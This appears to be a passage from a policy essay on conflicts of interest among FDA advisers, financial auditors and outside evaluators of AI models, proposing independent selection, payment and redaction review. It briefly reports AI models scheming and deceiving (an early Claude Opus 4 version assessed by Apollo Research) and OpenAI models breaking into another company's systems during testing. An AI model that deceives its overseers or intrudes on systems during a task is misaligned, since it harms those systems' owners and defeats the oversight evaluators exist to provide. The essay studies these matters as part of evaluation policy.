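*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor compared with members with no ties. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ clearly from members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48). The effect was largest for members who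 had served on advisory boards only for the sponsor, whose odds were 4.97 times those of members with no ties.

Financial ties can influence individual votes without often changing a panel's decision. Suppose 11 members vote independently and each has a 50% chance of voting yes, so the chance of a yes majority is also 50%. If three members have ties only to the sponsor and the odds ratio of 1.49 applies, each of the three has a 60% chance of voting yes, and the chance of a yes majority rises to 57%. If the three sit on the sponsor's advisory board, it rises to 74%. But if the evidence is strong enough to give members without ties an 80% chance of voting yes, the chance of a yes majority is about 99% or higher in every case. Many real votes are lopsided, and 34 of the 76 in the study by Lurie and colleagues were unanimous. Evidence about AI risk is often disputed, so votes on it may be close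 more often.

In Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020), Nejstgaard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies. Advisory committee reports were 20% more likely to favour a drug or device when financial conflicts were present, but the uncertainty ranged from 1% less likely to 45% more likely. When the review combined these reports with clinical guidelines, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, the difference was clearer, at 26% (9% to 44%). These studies can't prove that money caused the difference, because a company may choose advisers who already like its drug. The reviewers judged 15 of the 21 studies to be at risk of this kind of confounding.

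The review found only one study of non-financial interests. In that study, guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, but it covered only 12 guidelines, so the result could be due to chance. An AI panel might have a similar problem if most of its members had made their careers warning about AI or developing it.

Pham-Kanter's finding about multiple ties applies only partly to AI. If a panel is judging one company's model, a member with ties to several companies may have little reason to favour any of them. But if a panel is deciding whether all companies should slow down, ties to five AI companies are worse than a tie to one, because all five could lose from the same recommendation.

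### Ties that screening misses

FDA's form covers current interests and jobs under negotiation, but not money that a member hopes to receive later. The journal Science (2018) looked at 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Over nearly four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, and seven received more than $1 million.

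One adviser, the cardiologist Jonathan Halperin, voted in 2010 to approve AstraZeneca's anticlotting drug Brilinta, and the company later declared nearly $2 million in research funding linked to him. Halperin told Science that the money went to Duke University for a major study of the drug, and that the prospect of payments hadn't influenced him. AstraZeneca said it was not aware of any effort to support advisers after they had served.

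Companies want to work with leading specialists whether or not they advise the FDA, so the payments alone don't show that anyone rewarded a vote. Comparing these doctors with equally prominent ones who never served would be a fairer test. Still, a member can expect such offers, and that expectation can bias a vote even if nobody has promised anything.

Screening can also miss indirect ties through nonprofits. Most FDA drug committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who often belong to advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in a group that received money from drug companies, and at 11% the sponsor itself was a donor. The section of the form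 meant for reporting such ties, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form. An AI panel that reserves seats for civil society could have the same problem, since AI companies and their investors fund nonprofits too.

### When officials replace or bypass a panel

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He said the panel was "plagued with persistent conflicts of interest". The Nightly's *RFK Jr. removes all members of CDC panel advising US on vaccines*, which quotes him, notes that members already had to follow disclosure rules and that no problems had arisen for years. Healthcare Purchasing News' *HHS Removes All ACIP Members to Be Replaced With New People* (2025) points out that he didn't specify any conflicts.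 The president of the Infectious Diseases Society of America called his allegations about the committee's integrity "completely unfounded", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS overhauls CDC’s vaccine advisory committee*.

Kennedy also wrote that without the dismissals, the administration couldn't have appointed a majority of new members until 2028 (Mitchell (2025), in *RFK Jr. Removes All 17 Members of Vaccine Advisory Committee*). That reason for the dismissals applies whether or not any member had a conflict. If three members had owned shares in vaccine makers, he could have told them to sell the shares or withdraw. Removing everyone would make sense as a remedy for conflicts only if nearly everyone had a serious one. The charge of conflict therefore looks at least partly like a pretext for gaining control of the panel.

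He may have sincerely believed that the committee was too close to industry, but that is a disagreement about its judgment, and he could have defended the dismissals on those grounds. A panel needs rules that separate conflicts of interest from disagreements about judgment. Before a minister removes a member for a conflict, an ethics officer who doesn't report to the minister should publish a finding about that member, and any replacement should have to pass the same test. The rules could also limit how many members a government can replace in one year.

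An agency can also stop consulting a panel. In the Harvard Gazette's December 2025 interview *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings*, a researcher said that FDA had cancelled nearly all its advisory committee meetings under the current administration. The agency was holding ad hoc panels instead, the researcher said, and some of their members had apparent intellectual conflicts on the administration's favourite topics. FDA held five of these "expert panels" in 2025 and told GAO that the federal law on advisory committees doesn't apply to them. Click2Houston's *FDA's new expert panels are rife with financial conflicts and fringe views* describes concerns that the agency is using them to get around federal rules.

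In April 2025, FDA announced that it would restrict employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official committee members, except where the law requires it or nobody else has the expertise. Serebrov (2025), in *Clarification*, expected little practical effect on drug and device committees because their industry members typically can't vote. In March 2026, GAO recommended that FDA set a date for its overdue guidance and, until then, publish how it decides who has a conflict. The health department agreed.

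### Three panels on AI

The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members from universities, companies, governments and civil society. The Secretary-General recommended them, and the UN voted to approve them in February 2026 (Euronews, 2026). They serve in a personal capacity without pay, according to Citizen Portal. The panel elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

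The UN chose the members of its AI panel from more than 2,600 applicants and assessed their declarations of interests before nominating them, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026). Where necessary, it agreed safeguards such as recusal, so a declared conflict did not automatically exclude a candidate. Less is known publicly about what happens after appointment. The resolution that created the panel didn't specify who would write its rules of procedure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By contrast, the UN's panels on climate change and biodiversity each have a plenary of all member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

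Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues that the panel's first report should have explained how it discloses and manages members' interests and donors' influence. The report names the donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but omits how much each gave.

The European Union also has a scientific panel, which advises on enforcing its AI Act. Under Article 68 of the Act, the European Commission selects the experts, who must publicly declare their interests and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Requiring independence from every provider is better for AI than a rule that covers only ties to the company under review, because much of the panel's advice could affect the whole industry.

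The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence, and appointed Bengio to chair it. He had authority over its scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers, so his own interests carried more weight than those of any single member of a voting panel would. Kahl found that Bengio's last documented term as chair ended in March 2026.

### Disputed claims about the UN panel and its co-chair

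On 21 September 2026 the UN panel published its first brief on a specific topic, an assessment of how OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during testing. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel also warned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own.

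Four days later, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts", but this doesn't mean it accepted that the panel's findings were biased. The UN had screened members for conflicts before nominating them, so it may have known about some of these ties and already agreed how to handle them. Publishing the members' declarations of interest and any safeguards would let outsiders check whether it had.

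The brief was critical of OpenAI, which is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the panel protects companies its members' donors invested in. But the panel could still be biased towards alarm, since some AI investors, such as Jaan Tallinn, are themselves alarmed about AI.

Kahl raises different questions about Bengio, who has held several public roles at once. In April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, to support the International AI Safety Report. It held no competition for the contract, partly because of Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair. Kahl accepts that this was practical, since the writers worked for Bengio, and Mila could employ them. The government assessed possible conflicts, as the law requires, but a minister wouldn't say whether it would publish even a summary of the assessment.

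Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds AI safety research. The programme later awarded LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, up to £697,756 over 21 months. The government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants and that the money goes to the organisation, not to Bengio. It didn't answer a question about what interests board members had declared or whether any had recused themselves. Keeping the board out of grant decisions is an important safeguard, but a board can also help its members' organisations by shaping the programme's priorities, and nobody outside the programme knows whether this one did so before the first call for applications.

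Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio, and nothing he reports shows that Bengio misused a role. But Bengio's roles make it harder to treat agreement between the panels as independent confirmation. If the UN panel, the EU panel and the International AI Safety Report all reached the same conclusion, a government might think that three separate groups of experts had checked it, even though Bengio had a part in all three. Each body should disclose which of its members also serve on the others.

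### Expertise or independence

Excluding everyone with a conflict can leave a panel with too little expertise. No cardiologist was present when one FDA panel assessed whether a diabetes drug harmed the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Halperin told *Science* that experience in the subject was better than "a bunch of unconflicted high school students". Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Conflict Of Interest Waivers Get Support From Study* reports that an FDA-commissioned analysis concluded that assembling committees without conflicts would be slow and expensive, and perhaps impossible in some fields.

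But Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 drug committees they studied kept their conflict rate at or below 20%, so some of the shortage of experts without conflicts may reflect how hard an agency looks for them. Such experts are scarce in AI too. But a panel that judges AI risk also needs people who can assess statistics, security and how other dangerous industries manage accidents, and many of them have never owned AI shares.

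A panel can hear from experts with conflicts without letting them vote. A 2007 law allowed the FDA to grant waivers for experts to take part on those terms. A draft FDA policy would have barred anyone with a financial conflict from voting, but the agency dropped that provision from the final version (Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Policy Allows Members With Financial Conflicts To Vote*). Some medical bodies bar members from voting only on the topics where they have a conflict. The *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* lists each author's industry ties and the sections on which they could not vote.

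Witnesses with financial conflicts can influence a panel even if they cannot vote. Under a broad definition of conflict, speakers from the public at FDA hearings who had a financial conflict were more than eight times as likely to support approval as those without one, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA can improve disclosure process*. An AI panel should therefore question company experts in an open session, publish what they submit, and then deliberate without them.

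Balancing members' financial interests, for example by seating someone with ties to OpenAI beside someone with ties to Anthropic, is a weaker solution because the interests may not offset each other. FDA advisers with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker tended to favour the drug, and two AI company shareholders could likewise agree that a rule affecting both companies was unnecessary. Balance makes more sense for opinions, which nobody can divest. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* treats "intellectual bias" separately from financial conflicts. A panel is more likely to notice the weak points in either case if some members expect AI to be very dangerous and others doubt that it will be.

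A cooling-off period would bar panel members, for perhaps two years after a vote, from accepting jobs, fees, shares or research money from the companies their advice affected. Some medical organisations already ask guideline authors to avoid such ties for a time afterwards. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, told Science that a ban on later payments would be "thorny" but worth discussing, even if some experts then refused to serve.

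Most panel members would lose little money during a cooling-off period. Of the 107 doctors in Science's analysis, 67 received $10,000 or less over nearly four years, and a panel could afford to compensate members for losses of that size. For the seven who received more than $1 million, a ban could have stopped major research, so they would be better as witnesses than as panel members. The UN panel would find a cooling-off period harder to impose because it doesn't pay its members.

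AI panels should also publish each member's vote with a short explanation. Without individual votes, nobody could have discovered that ties to a single company matter more than ties to several. Consensus reports omit individual votes, and the UN panel's first report didn't explain how the panel settles disagreements. Publishing votes would also let a government that wants to purge a panel see who disagreed with it, so members need secure terms before they can safely vote in public.

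## Choosing and paying outside evaluators and auditors

Before a panel can weigh evidence about an AI model, somebody has to run the tests, which can take weeks of work inside the company. AI companies increasingly bring in outside evaluators to do this. An evaluator that owns no shares in the company still has a conflict of interest, because the company hires it, pays it and can replace it. Rules about shareholdings would not cover this conflict.

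Suppose an evaluation firm earns $3 million a year from one AI company, a fifth of it profit, and expects to keep the contract for five years. The contract is then worth $3 million in profit. An adverse report that raises the chance of losing the whole contract from 10% to 40% would cost the firm $900,000 on average. That is four and a half times the weighted exposure of the staff evaluator with $4 million in company shares. The report's writer may also feel this pressure if her promotion depends on keeping clients happy.

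### The rules after Enron

Financial auditors have long worked under this arrangement, and the collapse of the energy company Enron in December 2001 showed how badly it can fail. Enron had hidden debts in partnerships outside its main accounts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen removed him from its work for the company.

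Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Four of its measures address the auditor's dependence on the client:

- **Consulting.** An audit firm may not sell certain other services to a listed company that it audits, such as bookkeeping, financial software design or internal auditing. It can still sell tax advice if the company's audit committee approves in advance.
- **Partner rotation.** The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over to colleagues after five years. The firm itself can stay indefinitely.
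- **Hiring.** The audit committee, which consists of independent directors, appoints, pays and oversees the auditor. Managers had often done this before.
- **A public overseer.** The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms and can punish them. Its money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so no single company can cut its budget in revenge for a bad inspection.

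The Act also makes an auditor wait a year before taking a top finance job at a client. But under the Act, each company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

### How well those rules worked

The evidence for the consulting ban is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit services were more likely to report earnings that just met analysts' forecasts, and made larger accounting adjustments that depended on managers' judgment. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) took better account of each company's performance and found that most of the link disappeared. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found no consistent link between companies later having to correct their accounts and the fees they paid their auditors for financial software design or internal auditing, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that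 bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections.

Banning auditors from selling consulting is hard to justify from the data, perhaps because an auditor who sells no consulting can still lose the audit fee. The ban may still be worth having for the sake of trust, because few outsiders would believe a firm that was reviewing its own software.

Findings on partner rotation are also mixed. In China, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors required more corrections to draft accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. In the United States, Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) found that companies discovered more past errors after a new partner took over, but that errors didn't become less common overall. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used the overseer's confidential data and found no decline in audit quality during a partner's five years and little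 sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. The Chinese result suggests that a partner may take more care when a successor is about to read the files. If so, a prompt check by someone else could provide the same benefit while keeping a partner who knows the client.

Hiring by the audit committee seems to protect auditors who deliver bad news, at least if the committee is independent of management. Carcello and Neal (2003) studied auditors who had warned that a client might not survive the coming year. Companies were less likely to dismiss these auditors if the audit committee was more independent and its members owned less stock. The data come from before the Act, when committees varied more. However, Beck and Mauldin (2014) found that audit fees fell further in the recession at companies with powerful finance chiefs, which suggests that managers were still negotiating with the auditor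 years after the Act had given that job to directors.

Inspections have somewhat better support. Some countries refused to admit the American overseer's inspectors, which let Lamoreaux (2016) compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections more often issued warnings about failing clients and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment. Inspections also depend on surprise. Staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the overseer planned to inspect and improved the files in advance, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty.

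### The Gujarat experiment

Unlike these studies, an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the client stops choosing and paying the auditor. Since 1996, a court order had required factories there with high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for some factories over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

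The sample had 473 factories around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new system, and the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory couldn't choose a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, so the factory couldn't withhold payment.
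3. Technical staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors had therefore wrongly reported at least 52% of factories as within the limit. The false readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect from auditors who knew what reading their clients needed to pass.

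Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for them and could now identify them.

Some auditors worked for factories in both groups during the same period. They reported more truthfully under the new system but still gave overly favorable reports on the factories that had hired them directly. The reform therefore did not work just by attracting more honest auditors.

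The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements began together. A reformer who copied only central payment would have no evidence that it works alone.

No one measured what the auditors believed, either. Most probably knew their old figures were wrong, since a long series of readings just below a limit is hard to record by accident. If so, the reform corrected figures that auditors had knowingly misreported. It may do less to correct motivated reasoning, although repeating a measurement can expose that too. Laboratory studies with auditors provide more direct evidence about belief.

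Smoke is also easier to audit than an AI model. Two technicians who sample the same chimney on similar days should get similar numbers, but two evaluators testing the same model for dangerous abilities may choose different tasks, give it different tools and disagree about what counts as success. Repeat checks would still work for the parts of an evaluation that produce a number, and a second expert could review the rest.

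### How AI evaluators get money and access

The nonprofit METR takes no money from AI companies, but it still needs their cooperation. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and says that these companies have provided access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies meter a model's use. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw that access.

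METR's access to Anthropic has grown quickly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its own report with and without redactions. For another review in March 2026, it shared five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools.

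*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, an essay by SE Gyges (2026), argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access at any time, and its people are too close to those they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to stay off the audit.

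The complaint about revocable access is hard to answer. METR's record is some evidence against the complaint about social ties, because it includes findings critical of Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the company's claims about the risks of AI that automates AI research and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a staff survey that Anthropic relied on had too few respondents and vague questions. Anthropic then widened METR's access. That is encouraging, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it good reason to keep working with a credible critic. One case also can't show what would happen after a finding that stopped a release.

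Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive their users, began in 2023 with charitable grants and relies on developers for early access to models. In 2025 it advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 because that version schemed and deceived so often. The public learned of this because Anthropic published the advice in its own report on the model. That year, Apollo also worked with OpenAI on a training method to reduce scheming. Such research is valuable, but Apollo would be a poor choice to certify that method for a regulator because it would be judging its own work. Congress stopped auditors from checking software they had designed for the same reason.

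Commercial evaluators have a more ordinary conflict. Irregular, the security firm whose founders disclosed in *AI Security Priorities* that they hold equity, sells testing to the companies it might criticise. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell Claude to large companies, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt that business, so checking only for dependence misses an important interest.

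### Who controls the evidence

METR's largest assessment so far shows how much power a company can keep over an evaluation without paying for it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, or roughly one for every 2,100 employees. The evaluators interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

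METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and its stated purpose was to withhold confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster.

That is a legitimate reason, and a reader who fears an AI race should want some of those details to stay secret. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and they could hide something embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart. They have to trust METR's conclusion, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who wanted to know whether the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 would need to see that evidence.

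METR had limited the damage from redactions by negotiating the right to disclose that Anthropic had made them and to say whether its findings depended on them. It could also state its main conclusions freely. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes Anthropic as having no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stresses that the company kept the authority to require some redactions. Both accounts are accurate, because Anthropic can remove the reasons for METR's conclusions but can't stop METR from publishing the conclusions themselves.

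Access to the private evidence let METR correct a misleading impression. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its separate review of that report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

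### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A funder can also control who knows about the funding. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. In December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

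Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about Epoch's partnership with OpenAI. A contractor for Epoch complained publicly in January 2025, and it emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them, and Epoch kept a separate set that OpenAI had not seen. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors earlier.

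Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it, but that version differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. The episode mostly damaged trust, because contributors might have refused to help, or asked for more of the problems to stay hidden, if they had known who was paying. The set of unseen problems was the best part of the arrangement because it let Epoch check the result without relying on anyone's promise. It would have been more useful if Epoch had run that check before the announcement.

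### What the rules mean by "independent"

Three sets of rules now refer to outside evaluators of advanced AI models, and they differ a great deal in how they treat independence.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's law on frontier AI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company use an outsider? | Yes, with exceptions | No, but it must report how far it used one | Yes |
| What makes the outsider independent? | No financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and freedom from its control when reaching conclusions | No test | No definition |
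| Who selects and pays? | The company | The company, if it uses one | The company |
| What if the company fails to comply? | The Code is voluntary, but signing it is a way to show compliance with binding duties | Civil penalties, mainly for failing to report or reporting falsely | Nothing specified |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most developed rule on when a company must use outside evaluators. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose a systemic risk, meaning serious harm on a large scale. The company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies an incentive to search half-heartedly.

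The Code sets no threshold for financial dependence, but the international ethics code for accountants does. It calls for extra safeguards when one listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, and the firm must generally resign if that lasts for five. The evaluation firm with the $3 million contract would exceed that limit if its total revenue were below $20 million. Many AI evaluators are small enough that a single large contract would put them over it.

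California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model. This approach relies on disclosure, which has the same weaknesses here as elsewhere, but it does let customers and journalists compare companies.

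The White House accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, is wider but vaguer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors overseeing the rest. This resembles Sarbanes-Oxley's structure for company accounts, but without the public overseer. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

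In December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The wording on the directors' committee is even softer. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January 2027.

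Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Desai (2026) acknowledges in *Schellman CEO* that her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but anyone can check her main point against the published commitments. A signatory could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, ask it to examine one minor control, renew the contract each year only if the report was favorable, and still meet the deadline. The White House left a similar gap in 2023, when seven companies promised President Biden some outside oversight. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments didn't say who would do the auditing.

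### Terms for an independent engagement

A better contract would settle four questions before the evaluator sees any evidence.

| Question | Term |
|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | A body outside the company, by lot from a list of qualified evaluators |
| Who pays? | The same body, from a pool that all large developers fund, at a fee fixed in advance |
| Who may end the engagement? | Only that body, for causes listed in the contract and with published reasons |
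| Who publishes the findings? | The evaluator, by a fixed date, after an outside reviewer has ruled on redactions |

A government agency, or a nonprofit with a board that AI companies don't control, could keep a list of evaluators and assign them to companies by lot. To qualify for a particular company, an evaluator should have no equity in it, no consulting or sales partnership with it, and no part in designing the safeguards under test. Its lead staff should also have to wait at least a year before taking a job at the company. Drawing lots will sometimes match skills less well than a careful choice would. If there are few qualified evaluators, the agency or nonprofit could first exclude any that lack the expertise for a given model and then draw from the three or four that remain.

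The pool that pays evaluators should cover computing and tokens as well as salaries, because a company can withdraw free tokens from an evaluator that relies on them. Ten evaluators at each of six companies would cost only $60 million a year, assuming $1 million per evaluator including computing. METR would have to decide whether money that passes through a pool still counts as money from AI companies. It has good reason to be strict, but if it declined the money, it could still serve without pay.

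The engagement should last about three years, long enough for evaluators to learn how the company works. The evidence on rotation is too weak to justify replacing them more often. A company that suspects a leak could suspend one person's access at once, and the outside body would then have a week to confirm or reverse the suspension. Companies are unlikely to share their most sensitive information without some such emergency power. The evaluator should be free to resign and explain why.

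The company may propose redactions to the published report, but someone with no stake in the company should decide whether each one protects security or only spares the company embarrassment. That reviewer would need security clearance and technical knowledge, so would most likely work at a government institute. Redactions that protect a commercial lead are harder to classify. A sensible rule would allow them for details such as training methods, but not for the size of a risk. The full text should go to the company's independent directors and a regulator, and the public version should state, as METR's does, how far its conclusions depend on the redacted material. No contract clause should stop an evaluator from naming its funder.

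The Gujarat reform also relied on repeat measurements, so the body should have a different evaluator repeat a random sample of tests, without telling the original team which ones. If an evaluator skewed the results of five tests out of 50, repeating five at random would catch at least one skewed result 42% of the time, and repeating ten would catch one 69% of the time.

No such body exists yet, and a company that must hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 can't wait for one. Its independent directors, preferably those without equity, could draw the auditor's name from a shortlist. They could place three years' fees with an outside trustee, who would release the money on a fixed schedule regardless of the findings. The contract could give the auditor the right to publish, with a retired judge or a government institute to settle disputes over redactions. Managers would still have some influence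 over the shortlist, but they could no longer punish an unwelcome report by declining to renew the contract.

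## Testing whether a remedy changes beliefs

An auditor with a guaranteed fee has less reason to hide a bad result, but the guarantee may not affect how the auditor interprets an ambiguous one. The Gujarat reform made pollution reports far more accurate, but nobody measured what the auditors believed. To learn whether a remedy changes beliefs, researchers need to know what people privately think and what they would have thought without the stake. Several experiments have come close to this by randomly assigning people to a side and paying them for accurate private answers.

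### How a stake affects private judgment

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) based the experiment in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* on a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Participants worked in pairs, one as plaintiff and one as defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and guessed how much a judge with the same papers had awarded, with a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000. They then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and legal fees rose every five minutes until they settled.

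Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only after reading it and writing down their guesses of the judge's award. Those who knew their side from the start guessed in its favour, although a slanted guess could only cost them the bonus. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, estimate that knowing early widened the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses by about $25,000, nearly as much as the actual award of $30,560. The likely explanation, given in Autor's notes, is that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

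Professional auditors are open to a similar influence. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. The half who imagined that the company had hired them approved 29% of its accounts, while the half who imagined working for an outside investor approved 21%. The auditors had good reason to be strict, since all of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and the title of the consent form mentioned bias.

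An auditor can approve an account without believing it is accurate, so that experiment can't show what the auditors believed. Moore and his colleagues therefore ran another with 112 members of the public. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a company, and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients. They then gave the experimenter a valuation that their clients never saw, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. In these private valuations, sellers' agents put the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

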